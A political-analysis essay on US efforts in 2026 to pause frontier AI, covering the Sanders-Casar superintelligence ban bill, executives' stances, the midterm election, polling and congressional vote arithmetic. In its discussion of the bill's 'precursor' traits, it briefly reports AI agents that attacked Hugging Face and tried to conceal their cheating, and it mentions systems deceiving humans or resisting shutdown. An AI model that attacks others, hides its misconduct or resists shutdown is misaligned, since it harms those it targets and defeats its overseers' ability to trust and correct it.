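In September Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, wrote on X that AI's builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" within the decade. ABC News' *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI* (2026) quoted the post. Coxon was well placed to know what his former colleagues believed. Their belief is weaker evidence about the danger, but it made the companies' silence harder to defend.

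### What the company heads asked for

In July, workers at the leading labs called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and other executives responded that they supported pacing AI's progress (CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* (2026)). In September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made new commitments, which the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) assessed.

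Reporters called all of this a slowdown, but the executives wanted different things. Dario Amodei of Anthropic came closest to a pause, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). He was open to one if inspectors could verify it and it included China, which he thought unlikely. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta worked with the White House on a voluntary agreement instead, as Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, recounts. On September 3 Sanders's office had listed the companies' earlier promises about what they would do if their technology outran their safeguards, and complained that none of them had taken meaningful steps to keep those promises. The table sets the promises beside what the heads of the companies asked for:

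| Company | Earlier promise | What its head asked for in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" (2023) | Amodei: a pause if it is "truly global"; otherwise, "pace the frontier in democracies with strong regulation" |
| OpenAI | "halt further development" (2025) | Altman: pacing AI's progress, and international oversight |
| Meta | "stop development" (2025) | Zuckerberg: an accord based on the companies' own safeguards |

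None of the three asked Congress to stop American companies while Chinese ones carried on.

### Whether the split helped

Political opportunity theory predicts that a movement gains when elites fall out, and some of the most powerful people in AI were now publicly disagreeing with the president. The clearest effect was on Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, who in the summer had kept his distance from a moratorium on data centers. On September 13 he said the country should "slow down the pace of development" and added that the CEOs had recently acknowledged the need, ABC News reported.

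The theory fits the timing of Sanders's actions less well. He had asked the labs to stop in August and announced his bill on September 3, more than a week before Jeffries spoke. He had also been attacking the industry for months, so he didn't need its approval. The split among elites better explains why cautious Democrats acted than why the boldest ones did.

A sudden change in public opinion is a less likely explanation. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 69 percent of Americans supported a six-month pause, and 64 percent said in late September 2026 that AI was developing too fast. The questions differ too much to establish a trend, but the results show no sign of a surge. The July attacks are harder to rule out, because they may have alarmed the executives and the politicians at the same time.

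The split also narrowed quickly. On September 29 several executives, including Elon Musk, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Franzen cites a Semafor report that Zuckerberg had started the discussions and circulated language later used in the accord. The accord relies on company-run safeguards, outside audits and oversight by company boards. It leaves room for later legislation but does not create a regulator. OpenAI's leaders were on different sides. While Altman was asking for oversight, the company's president, Greg Brockman, remained a major donor to Trump's super PAC and attended the PAC's dinner with Trump in October.

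Some on the left doubted that the executives were sincere. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggested that the real reason for a slowdown could be how fast Anthropic and OpenAI were spending their investors' money. A company spending that fast would benefit if its rivals had to slow down too. That is a reason to distrust the executives' motives, but they could still be right about the danger.

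The split probably helped the movement get a hearing but weakened its demand. A politician who wanted to sound alarmed could now call for "pacing" and quote Amodei, much as Reagan could endorse a freeze that would begin only after the Soviets agreed to reductions.

### What the ban bill would do

On September 23, the day after Trump's speech to the United Nations, Sanders unveiled his bill with Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI, according to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It appears to be the first bill in Congress that would pause frontier development.

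Under the bill, a system is a superintelligence if it can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. The definition also covers a system that could plan and carry out the "disempowerment of humanity", which the bill says could include overthrowing the U.S. government.

The word "match" makes this definition broader than most. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) described the ban as covering systems that exceed human ability, the usual meaning of the term. The industry calls a system that only equals people artificial general intelligence, and developers expect to build it first. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (Associated Press, 2026) noted that frontier models already solve complex problems at an expert level. In November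 the libertarian magazine Reason argued that the ban would criminalize today's AI. Whether it would do so depends on how many tasks make up a "broad range," which the sponsors' summary does not specify.

The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics." According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. A ban on superintelligence alone would be hard to enforce in time, because nobody may know a company is about to build one until it has. With the precursors banned too, officials could act on warning signs.

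But some of these signs have already appeared. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to conceal their cheating, so a strict regulator could conclude that OpenAI had already built a system with a precursor trait, while a lenient one could accept a company's assurance that it had trained the behavior away. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's bill would have officials test for deception and report the results, whereas Sanders and Casar's would outlaw systems capable of it. The ban is much stronger, and would give companies much more reason to fight over the definition in court.

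The pause on other advanced AI would last until a new federal regulator was operating and had set safety rules and a process for reviewing models. Casar said the pause would not cover all AI systems and that he hoped the technology would produce "medical breakthroughs." The sponsors' summary gives no threshold, such as an amount of computing power, for which systems count as advanced.

These conditions are administrative, so the pause would end when officials finish their work. The Superintelligence Statement of 2025 instead asked for broad scientific agreement that superintelligence would be safe. A president who disliked the pause could end it by rushing out weak rules, though refusing to set up the department would prolong it. The Department of Homeland Security opened about two months after Congress created it in 2002, but it mostly absorbed existing agencies. A department for AI would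 have to hire scarce experts and write complicated rules from scratch, so the pause would probably last at least a year.

The regulator would be a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, advised by a board of experts. After the pause, companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it. The department would monitor frontier systems at every stage, which closes the gap MIRI found in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which would let a company use a dangerous system internally. The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown, and the destruction of any superintelligence.

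The penalties are far harsher than those in other American AI proposals. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compared to the sentences for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty," a phrase that usually means dissolving them. New York's law, by contrast, imposes fines of at most a few million dollars.

The United States would work with allies, use export controls and seek agreements to ban superintelligence everywhere, but the American pause would not wait for any of this. Casar acknowledged that some critics, including people in the industry, objected to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement, a familiar objection about China. Sanders responded with a Cold War example, telling Cappelletti that even Reagan, an "arch-conservative," had understood that he had to negotiate a nuclear treaty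 with Gorbachev. But Reagan kept building weapons while he negotiated, so the example is a good argument for talking to China but a poor one for pausing first.

### Two sponsors and some reluctant allies

Roll Call and the Associated Press named only Sanders and Casar as sponsors when the bill came out. By comparison, the House version of Sanders's data center moratorium had nine cosponsors in June. Some current employees of AI companies supported the ban bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said of superintelligence that "we shouldn't be playing such games." Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thought the current path would most likely end in catastrophe for humanity.

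Brendan Steinhauser, the Republican strategist who is chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, did not endorse the ban. He said Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously," but he wanted "a more measured approach." Earlier that month he had called for Trump and Xi Jinping to make an enforceable deal to end the AI race. His reluctance matters because Republicans who worry about AI would be more likely to listen to him than to Sanders.

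Other objections came from people who wanted different AI rules. Wimbish and Dayen asked why Democrats were panicking when the government could use existing laws. Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance expert, told Newsweek it was uncertain whether the government had any legal mechanism for an industry-wide pause. She expected restraints aimed at particular harms, product liability and tighter export controls. Existing laws might well punish a company whose agents hack someone, but they would do less about a system that nobody can shut down, because courts usually act after the damage is done.

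Sanders's allies hoped that other politicians would come to support the ban before 2028. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reported that progressives saw it as a top priority for Congress and for Democrats who might run for president. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," Sanders said.

### Jeffries and the 107 Democrats

Jeffries did not attach his call for a slowdown to any bill. House Democrats were due to meet two days later, and he promised that AI would be a high priority. When he described in the same interview what a Democratic majority would do, he listed the costs of living, gas, groceries and housing, then health care and corruption, but did not mention AI.

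On September 16, 107 House Democrats, about half the total, asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a seven-week recess and hold votes on AI safeguards. Sam Liccardo, George Whitesides, Ted Lieu and Lori Trahan led the effort, according to *Action, not vacation* (Stan, 2026). "The American people need action, not vacation," Liccardo said. Johnson signaled the same day that the recess would go ahead. On September 17, the day the recess was due to begin, Jeffries and two other Democratic leaders publicly pressed Republicans to stay.

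This many Democrats could join because they didn't have to agree on a policy. Members of the group said in CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) that "reasonable minds may disagree about precisely how Congress should regulate" AI, but that Congress had to act. Liccardo had argued earlier in 2026 that Congress should not stop AI innovation. His leading role is good evidence that the 107 were not asking for a pause.

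The appeal also carried little political risk for them. Johnson was never likely to cancel a recess seven weeks before an election, so nobody had to vote on anything. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) found that the only AI measure with a plausible chance in Congress before November was a "relatively toothless" one about electricity costs. Still, Democrats in competitive districts had now put their names to the claim that AI was an emergency, which few of them would have done a year earlier.

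Possible presidential candidates also became more willing to take positions on AI. Governor Gavin Newsom of California, who had not replied to Axios in August, signed an order in September to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI on September 22. Both offered safety rules, which let them respond to the alarm without joining Sanders.

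### The midterm election

On November 3 Democrats won the House and the Senate. They took Senate seats from Republicans in Iowa, Kansas, Maine, North Carolina, Ohio, South Carolina and Texas. They had last won a Senate race in Kansas in 1932. From January, Democrats would decide which bills reached the floor of either chamber, though Trump could still veto any that passed.

The election produced "no single Democratic AI mandate," as Franzen put it. The super PAC results aren't evidence of one either, because most of the groups' ads were about other subjects. Two other results are more informative about AI.

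Local voters decided 41 ballot measures on data centers, and 40 went against the industry, a better record than the Nuclear Freeze's in 1982, when it won about nine in ten of its contests. But these voters were deciding about buildings, and Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* reported that higher utility bills, noise and other local problems drove much of the opposition.

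The other result is from a survey in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their decision. That is a high figure for a subject that almost nobody named as the country's most important problem in 2023. But voters ranked other factors higher, and a person can call several factors major. The question also combined AI with data centers, so it can't distinguish voters worried about superintelligence from those worried about electric bills, and the answers don't show which policy voters wanted. Sanders told CNN that AI had become "a major campaign issue all over the country," and the figure supports him, but it does not show that voters elected Democrats to pause AI.

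### From Ansari to Slotkin

Some Democrats claimed a mandate anyway. The day after the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wrote on X that the party's agenda on its first day in power "needs to be a pause on advanced AI development," along with regulation and a ban on superintelligence. By putting the pause first, she ranked these priorities more clearly than the party's leaders had.

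According to Reason, Casar moved toward a narrower measure in November, naming a ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban would avoid the argument over whether a chatbot matches human ability. It would also target the process that worries many researchers most, because AI that improves itself could advance faster than anyone can test it. But frontier models already write much of the code their developers use, so Congress would have to decide how much help from AI counts as self-improvement. Depending on how broadly Congress defined the term, the ban could change little or stop most frontier research.

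In a Senate speech in early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and asked his colleagues for "immediate and bold action," including a pause and a ban on superintelligence. Unlike a president, he could not declare a legal emergency, so the speech was a request for attention. In securitization theory, this was a securitizing move, and he needed other people's votes for it to have any effect.

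Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan wants an immediate pause on the most advanced AI models, new data centers and sales of powerful chips to China, Popli (2026) reported on December 7 in *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*. "Republicans had their shot and they did absolutely nothing," she said. Her plan also includes an AI Bill of Rights, according to McNamara (2026) in *US Sen. Elissa Slotkin calls for moratorium on advanced AI projects*.

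Slotkin, a former CIA analyst from a swing state, is much closer to the party's center than Sanders. Because she presents the pause as a national security issue, opponents will find it harder to dismiss it as a left-wing attack on business. Stopping chip sales partly addresses the fear that China would catch up, although it could make Beijing less willing to join a mutual pause.

Slotkin (2026) called a joint committee of both chambers and both parties "the first step." She wanted it to have "full power to pass laws and conduct oversight" of the industry, like the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that Congress created in 1946. No committee can pass laws alone, but the atomic energy committee had the unusual power to send bills to both chambers. An AI committee with the same power could keep a hostile committee from blocking a pause bill. But members of the old committee became some of the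 strongest promoters of nuclear power, and critics complained that they were too close to the industry they oversaw. Congress abolished the committee in 1977.

Other Democrats were organizing around a milder position. Twenty-six House members, seven of them Republicans, launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus on November 19, according to Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*. Its chairs, Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran, plan to promote bipartisan safety bills and arrange briefings after AI security incidents. Whitesides complained that Washington too often treated AI as a choice between doing nothing and banning it altogether, which he called "a false choice."

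He is right that safety rules lie between the two, but so does a temporary pause, and his caucus has not proposed one. Seven Republicans could join partly for that reason. By early December, Democrats were asking for very different things:

| Who | Demand | Would it pause frontier AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar | A ban on superintelligence, and a pause until a new department has rules | Yes |
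| Ansari | A pause, regulation and a ban on superintelligence | Yes |
| Elizabeth Warren | A pause on advanced AI | Yes |
| Slotkin | A pause on advanced models, data centers and chip sales to China | Yes |
| Abdul El-Sayed, senator-elect from Michigan | A ban on superintelligence and a new agency | Only at that threshold |
| Jeffries | A slower pace of development | Not specified |
| The 107 House Democrats | Votes on AI safeguards | No |
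| Whitesides and Beyer | "Targeted" safety rules | No |

At least five members of Congress had called for a pause, all of them Democrats except Sanders, an independent who votes with them. That is five more than in 2024, but a small share of the roughly 260 members then on the Democratic side.

### Neither party owns AI

Two polls from the fall suggest that voters had not begun to see AI safety as a Democratic issue. If they had, more politicians would have a reason to join the five. In September Axios reported that a New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small edge over Democrats on AI, although Trump had just called the danger a hoax.

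The Associated Press and the NORC research center at the University of Chicago polled 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that about four in ten trusted neither party on AI and nearly two in ten trusted both equally. The remaining four in ten or so were split between the parties. Only about half of Democrats, and about the same share of Republicans, thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI.

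Democrats had an obvious opening, since 67 percent of adults in the same poll disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. About eight in ten thought it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah who disliked Trump's position, doubted that Democrats would do better. "Maybe they would definitely tout it," she told the reporters, but she wanted to see results first. Her doubt fits Petrocik's view that parties own the issues they are known for solving, because Democrats had not yet solved anything on AI.

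Both polls asked about trust or competence, and neither reported which party people associate with the dangers of AI. That association can change before trust or perceived competence does. Both polls were also too early to measure any effect of the election or of Slotkin's plan. In the Associated Press poll, about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, so the parties' voters may have started to diverge on the pace of AI even though neither party had won their confidence.

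### Whether Democrats have adopted the pause

A party has taken up the demand for a pause when it puts the demand in its platform, defends it in elections and spends legislative time on it. The Democrats' 2024 platform does not mention a pause, and they will not adopt a new platform until 2028. Party leaders could commit themselves sooner, for example by including a pause in their program for the new Congress, but neither Jeffries nor Chuck Schumer appears to have endorsed a pause. The House Democrats' AI commission is due to give Jeffries its framework by the end of the year. Including a pause would be a substantial change, because the commission's leaders have spent most of 2026 working on federal safety rules.

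A few Democrats have met the election condition, but the party as a whole has not. El-Sayed won in Michigan after calling for a ban on superintelligence. Most Democrats who discussed AI in the campaign talked about data centers, jobs or the power of technology companies. They can claim that voters approved of restraining the industry, but not yet that the party won while defending a pause, because few of its candidates proposed one for Republicans to attack.

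It is too early to judge the condition about legislative time. Democrats controlled neither chamber in 2026, and the 107 members who asked for floor time wanted it for safeguards. Wilkins (2026) reported in *New Democratic Congressional Majority Preparing Barrage of AI Legislation* that incoming Democrats were already preparing many AI bills, so a pause will have to compete for attention with bills that more of them support. The Sanders–Casar bill will expire with the old Congress in early January unless it passes first, which nobody expects, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Hearings would then be a weak sign of commitment, and a committee vote would be a stronger one. For comparison, House Democrats gave the Nuclear Freeze 42 hours of debate in 1983.

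Daniel Schlozman's work on movements and parties suggests also asking whether anyone could punish Democrats for dropping the pause. In early December it is hard to name a group that could. The large unions want other things from AI policy, people living near data centers can get what they want without a pause, and Anthropic, the biggest donor on the safety side, would accept a pause only if it were global.

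## Would a party divide over AI risk help or hurt a pause?

If the Democrats adopted the demand for a pause, it would gain one party's support but might lose the other's. Whether that would help depends on how much Republican support there is to lose. Many Republican voters support a pause, but very few Republican politicians do.

### Voters are closer together than politicians

The most direct poll on a pause came out on September 9, 2026, six days after Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced their ban bill. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a temporary pause on advanced AI combined with a permanent ban on superintelligence. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that 68 percent supported the proposal and 25 percent opposed it. Support was 72 percent among Democrats, 70 percent among independents and 63 percent among Republicans.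 If each group made up about a third of the sample, the true gap between Democrats and Republicans could be from 3 to 15 points.

Common Dreams did not say who commissioned the poll. It also did not print the question, so it is unclear whether respondents heard Sanders's name. The poll was taken before September 14, when Donald Trump first called the danger a hoax, so it does not reflect any effect his statement had on voters.

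Support was about as high a year earlier. In Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), 67 percent of 1,509 adults favored a pause on systems that can outperform humans at most tasks, and 16 percent opposed it. Verasight described the pause as a proposal by "some experts" that would last until stronger regulations were in place.

Advocates also cite other polls. In *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, Krueger (2026) wrote that 70 percent of Democrats would support American companies pausing on their own until Congress acts, citing an October CNBC report. He did not give the Republican figure, which was presumably lower. He also cited September polls by the Wall Street Journal and Politico as evidence that Americans "of all political stripes" favor a pause. News organizations have less stake in the results than Krueger, who founded a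 nonprofit that warns the public about AI.

Support for a pause looks weaker when voters can choose something milder. The AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, made respondents choose between options, each paired with its strongest objection. Its report *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) said that voters preferred required safeguards to both a ban and no regulation. Someone who prefers safeguards can still say yes to a pause if a pollster offers nothing else. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) described a late September survey of 1,000 registered voters by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette, in which a smaller majority, 58 percent, opposed companies building superintelligent AI. The survey defined superintelligence as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything.

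The gap between the parties depends heavily on the question. Three other polls from 2026 help show how: one from the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania; one in Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* (2026); and the late September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, covered in Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026).

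| What respondents said | Pollster and date | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting the public interest should come first | Fox News, May | 83% | 77% | 6 |
| Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | Data for Progress, September | 72% | 63% | 9 |
| AI is developing too quickly | AP-NORC, September | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Government has done "too little" to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | 77% | 53% | 24 |
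| The United States should coordinate with other countries on AI rules | Fox News, May | About 60% | About 40% | About 20 |

Majorities of both parties agreed on the first four questions, and researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) still described AI as "a relatively nonpartisan issue" in July. But the parties split on coordination with other countries, with most Republicans wanting the United States to act alone. That is a problem for a mutual pause, which would address the objection about China but can't work without coordination. Labow also reports a wide gap between the parties over how much the government should prioritize competition with other countries.

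Politicians are much further apart. In June 2026 NOTUS sorted 256 members of Congress into camps by their public statements and bills. Nearly 70 percent of the Republicans were generally positive about AI, and nearly 60 percent of the Democrats were generally critical. Fewer than 15 percent of either party belonged to the opposite camp. The reporter, Anusha Mathur, called the method subjective, and a member who had said little about AI might not appear. She also emailed every member to check the labels. Staff for Democrats she had labeled "critical" called in some alarm, and about a dozen of those members ended up under "mixed." Only one Republican office asked for a change, from "mixed" to very positive.

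Republicans in Congress had settled on a position by the summer, while many Democrats were still nervous about theirs. A member could also count as a critic of AI for defending state laws or worrying about privacy, without supporting a pause.

Local officials were less divided, at least in 2023. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 500 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and a similar number a year later, after ChatGPT came out. Support for regulating AI rose from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats and from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans. Officials from the two parties expected similar effects from AI but disagreed more about what the government should do. The surveys took place before these Republicans had been told that regulation meant losing to China. But they show that support for regulation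 can rise quickly among Republican officials without falling among Democrats.

### What a party could do with a pause

Broad agreement among voters often produces no law. The Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) counted 106 policies that majorities of both Democrats and Republicans supported nationally. Congressional leaders have to choose which popular proposals get floor time. A proposal can wait indefinitely if both parties' voters like it but neither party's voters will punish inaction.

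A party can change this by giving the proposal a bill number, hearings and a vote that members have to explain to their constituents, and by recruiting candidates who already believe in it. William Lawrence, a co-founder of the climate group Sunrise Movement, called for a pause on both AI models and data centers as the Democratic nominee in Michigan's 7th district. In November he beat the Republican incumbent, Tom Barrett. It was a good year for almost any Democrat, but the House will now have a member who campaigned for a pause.

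Party conflict can also lead the rival party to adopt the idea. Krueger points out that Kelly Ayotte, New Hampshire's Republican governor, adopted the call for a data center moratorium before the election and won. He contrasts her with Greg Abbott of Texas, who lost to a Democrat campaigning for a moratorium, but Abbott had also moved in that direction by freezing grid approvals for data centers in August. And a data center moratorium is easier for a Republican to accept than a pause on AI, because Trump has not made opposing the moratorium a test of loyalty in the same way.

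Climate policy is the best example of a party succeeding alone. Democrats kept pursuing climate legislation through about two decades of failed votes, and in 2022 they passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law in American history, without a Republican vote in either chamber. No bipartisan coalition had come close to passing a law on that scale. Three years later Trump and a Republican Congress repealed or phased out many of its clean energy tax credits.

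The Affordable Care Act of 2010 also passed without Republican votes, but it survived. In 2017 the Senate rejected the last serious attempt to repeal it, 51 to 49. By then millions of people had health insurance that they would have lost. A pause gives nobody a benefit they would notice losing, so its chances of surviving would be closer to the climate law's than the health law's, or worse. During a pause, companies could keep buying chips and improving their methods on paper. If a new government lifted it after two years, they might recover much of the lost time within months.

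A pause would still be hard to reverse if it were a law, because its opponents would need the same 60 senators to repeal it that its supporters had needed to pass it. An executive order like President Biden's has no such protection. But if the law were like the Sanders–Casar bill, a hostile president could end the pause early by approving weak rules.

### How Republicans learned to doubt climate science

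Party conflict can also drive away voters who already support a proposal. Republicans and Democrats differed only modestly on global warming in the early 1990s. The usual explanation for the wider split that followed is that fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks spread doubt and Republicans believed it.

In *Party Elites or Manufactured Doubt?* (2018) and *Party Cues in the News* (2021), the political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula analyzed whose views appeared in major American news outlets' climate coverage from the 1980s to 2014. Organized skeptics received less attention than the usual explanation implies. Politicians received increasing attention, and the clearest messages came from Democrats who wanted action. Republican leaders appeared less often and were less consistent.

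Merkley and Stecula then compared the coverage with polls over the same years. Skepticism among Republican voters tended to rise after messages from Democratic leaders became more common in the news. They interpret this to mean that many Republicans turned against the cause because they saw Democrats supporting it, without needing their own leaders to tell them what to think.

This evidence is about timing, so it can't establish the cause. Democrats talked most about the climate when they were proposing laws that would cost money, and Republicans may have been reacting to the cost. Voters also hear from talk radio, churches and friends, none of which appears in an archive of newspapers and television news. Experiments suggest that policy matters as well as party. In *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011), John Bullock gave people a description of a health policy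 and the parties' positions on it. The description influenced their opinions at least as much as the positions did.

If Merkley and Stecula are right, though, Sanders may put Republicans off a pause even when everything he says is reasonable. A campaigner who wants Republican votes would rather Republicans heard about a pause from a pastor, a general or an OpenAI engineer. Republicans also have a cue on AI that most of them lacked on climate in the 1990s, because the leader of their own party has taken a loud position. His message and Sanders's now both push loyal Republicans away from a pause.

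At the end of September, two weeks after Trump's "hoax" remark and days after he attacked AI regulation at the United Nations, 54 percent of Republicans in the AP-NORC poll still thought AI was developing too quickly. But two weeks is too short to judge his influence, since Republicans took well over a decade to reach their present views on the climate. A pollster could test the effect of party cheaply by describing the same pause to everyone and randomly naming Sanders, Steve Bannon or nobody as its sponsor. Any drop in Republican support when Sanders was named would show campaigners how much a Democratic label hurts the proposal.

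### When a president takes a stand

Members of Congress respond to party even more reliably than voters do. In *Beyond Ideology* (2009), the political scientist Frances Lee studied about 8,600 Senate votes from 1981 to 2004 to find out how much of the conflict between the parties came from differences in belief. She separated votes on left-right questions, such as taxes, from votes on matters with no obvious liberal or conservative side, such as whether to send people to Mars.

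Nearly 4,000 of the votes were on subjects like Mars. The parties split on about a third of these when the president took no position, and on more than half when the president took one. On subjects like taxes, where the parties already disagreed, a president's involvement widened the split.

Lee's explanation is that the parties compete as teams. A president who wins a vote looks effective, which helps everyone in the president's party at the next election, so the other party gains by making the president lose. The parties can therefore split over a subject like Mars even if nobody has an opinion about it. Presidents also tend to choose important and contested issues, which would raise the number of party-line votes even if their involvement had no effect. Sorting votes by subject doesn't completely remove that problem.

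AI looks like one of Lee's cases, because superintelligence has no natural place on the left or right, and in 2023 the first reactions in Congress did not follow party lines. Representative Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, told NOTUS that Trump's hands-off approach "really set things back in Congress." Vince Fong, a California Republican, also pointed to Trump's influence, calling him the strongest voice on why America must lead in AI. Both spoke months before Trump's "hoax" remark.

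This weakens the argument that Democrats should hold back for the sake of bipartisanship. Trump has already divided Congress, and Democratic silence would not bring Republicans back. The argument may apply better to 2029. If a Democratic president made a pause the centerpiece of their first year, then going by Lee's findings, Republicans who might have voted for it quietly would oppose it.

A Republican president could win support for a pause from both parties. After Ronald Reagan signed the treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles, the Senate approved it in May 1988 by 93 to 5. Democrats had spent years asking for arms control and would have found it hard to vote no, and most Republicans followed their president. If Trump agreed with Xi Jinping on a mutual pause, he could probably get it through the Senate faster than Sanders could get his bill out of committee. Nothing Trump has said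 suggests that he wants to, but the possibility is a reason for supporters of a pause to keep talking to people around him.

### The marchers who went home

Campaigners also have to think about how a Democratic victory would affect their own supporters. Michael Heaney and Fabio Rojas studied this in the movement against the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. From January 2007 to December 2009 they surveyed 5,398 people at antiwar protests around the country, asking about their politics and their reasons for coming. They also interviewed the movement's leaders. They published the results in a 2011 article, *The Partisan Dynamics of Contention*, and a 2015 book, *Party in the Street*.

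At least tens of thousands of people marched in Washington in January 2007. By the end of 2009, national antiwar protests drew a few thousand people or fewer. The wars had not ended, and President Obama sent tens of thousands more troops to Afghanistan in his first year. But Democrats had largely stopped coming to protests, while people who belonged to no party or a small one were more likely to keep coming.

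Heaney and Rojas explain that many of the marchers were loyal to both the peace movement and the Democratic Party. These loyalties didn't conflict while George W. Bush, a Republican, was president. After Obama won, marching against the war meant opposing their own party's president, and most marchers sided with the party. As the crowds shrank, so did donations, and the largest antiwar coalition ran out of money to organize.

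Part of the decline probably also happened because the war in Iraq was becoming less deadly for Americans, Bush had agreed to a withdrawal date, and the financial crisis gave people other worries. But these events don't explain as well why Democrats left faster than other marchers, who knew about them too.

AI campaigners are in a position worryingly similar to that of the antiwar movement in 2006. In November of that year, Democrats won both chambers of Congress under an unpopular Republican president, partly because of the war. In November 2026 they did so again, with AI as one of the issues. Some people who joined the cause because they dislike Trump and his technology donors will feel in January that the right people are in charge. More may feel that way if a Democrat becomes president in 2029.

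In one sense, the AI safety movement has less to lose than the antiwar movement did, because its protests have been small and have never depended on crowds of Democrats. If it grows quickly in 2027 by recruiting people angry at Trump, it will acquire that dependence. Organizers can measure it as Heaney and Rojas did, by asking people at their events which party they support and why they came.

Pause supporters can also get promises early. A Democrat who wants their help in the 2028 presidential primaries can specify in writing which systems the pause would cover and what would end it, and supporters can hold a president to those terms more easily than to "responsible pacing." An organization with its own members and money, and some Republicans on its board, is more likely to still be around to object when the president backs away from the promise.

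### Six senators, or thirteen

The Congress elected in November will sit through 2027 and 2028, all under Trump, whose term runs until January 20, 2029. Democrats had 47 senators before the election and took seven seats from Republicans, so they will have 54 if they lost none of their own. They won 215 House seats in 2024 and flipped more than 40 in 2026, so they should have about 255 of the 435.

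Ending a filibuster takes 60 senators, so even with all 54 Democrats in favor, a pause bill would need six Republicans. Trump could then veto it. Overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. That would require 13 Republican senators and about 35 House Republicans.

These are minimums, because each Democrat who votes no has to be replaced by a Republican. If ten Democratic senators voted no, it would take 16 Republicans to break a filibuster and 23 to override a veto. Losing just ten is an optimistic assumption, since only three sitting senators on the Democratic side, Sanders, Elizabeth Warren and Elissa Slotkin, had called for a pause by early December.

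The Republicans who remain will also be harder to persuade than those who lose their seats. A wave election removes members from competitive places first, so most of those left represent safe states and districts, where the main danger is a primary challenger endorsed by Trump.

Some Democrats will want to abolish the filibuster, which 51 senators could do. That would help a pause only under a president who would sign the bill, and Trump would veto it.

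| Route | Votes in Congress | Republicans needed if all Democrats agree | What it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary law that Trump signs | 60 senators, House majority | 6 senators | Impose a pause |
| Law over Trump's veto | 67 senators, 290 representatives | 13 senators, about 35 representatives | Impose a pause |
| Treaty with China | 67 senators | 13 senators | Impose a mutual pause, if a president negotiates one |
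| Annual spending bill that Trump signs | 60 senators, House majority | 6 senators | Limit what the government buys, funds or permits |
| Budget bill that Trump signs | 51 senators, House majority | None | Tax large training runs |
| Hearings and subpoenas | Committee majority | None | Expose what companies know |
| State law | None | None in Congress | Bind companies that operate or sell in the state |

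Congress can attach conditions to spending bills that the president needs, but this has not always worked. In 1973 it used one to force Richard Nixon to stop bombing Cambodia. He vetoed the first version but, weakened by Watergate, accepted a second with a deadline of August 15. In 2007 Democrats attached a timetable for leaving Iraq to a war funding bill. George W. Bush vetoed it on May 1, and the House voted 222 to 203 to override, far short of the two-thirds required. Congress gave him the money without the timetable later that month.

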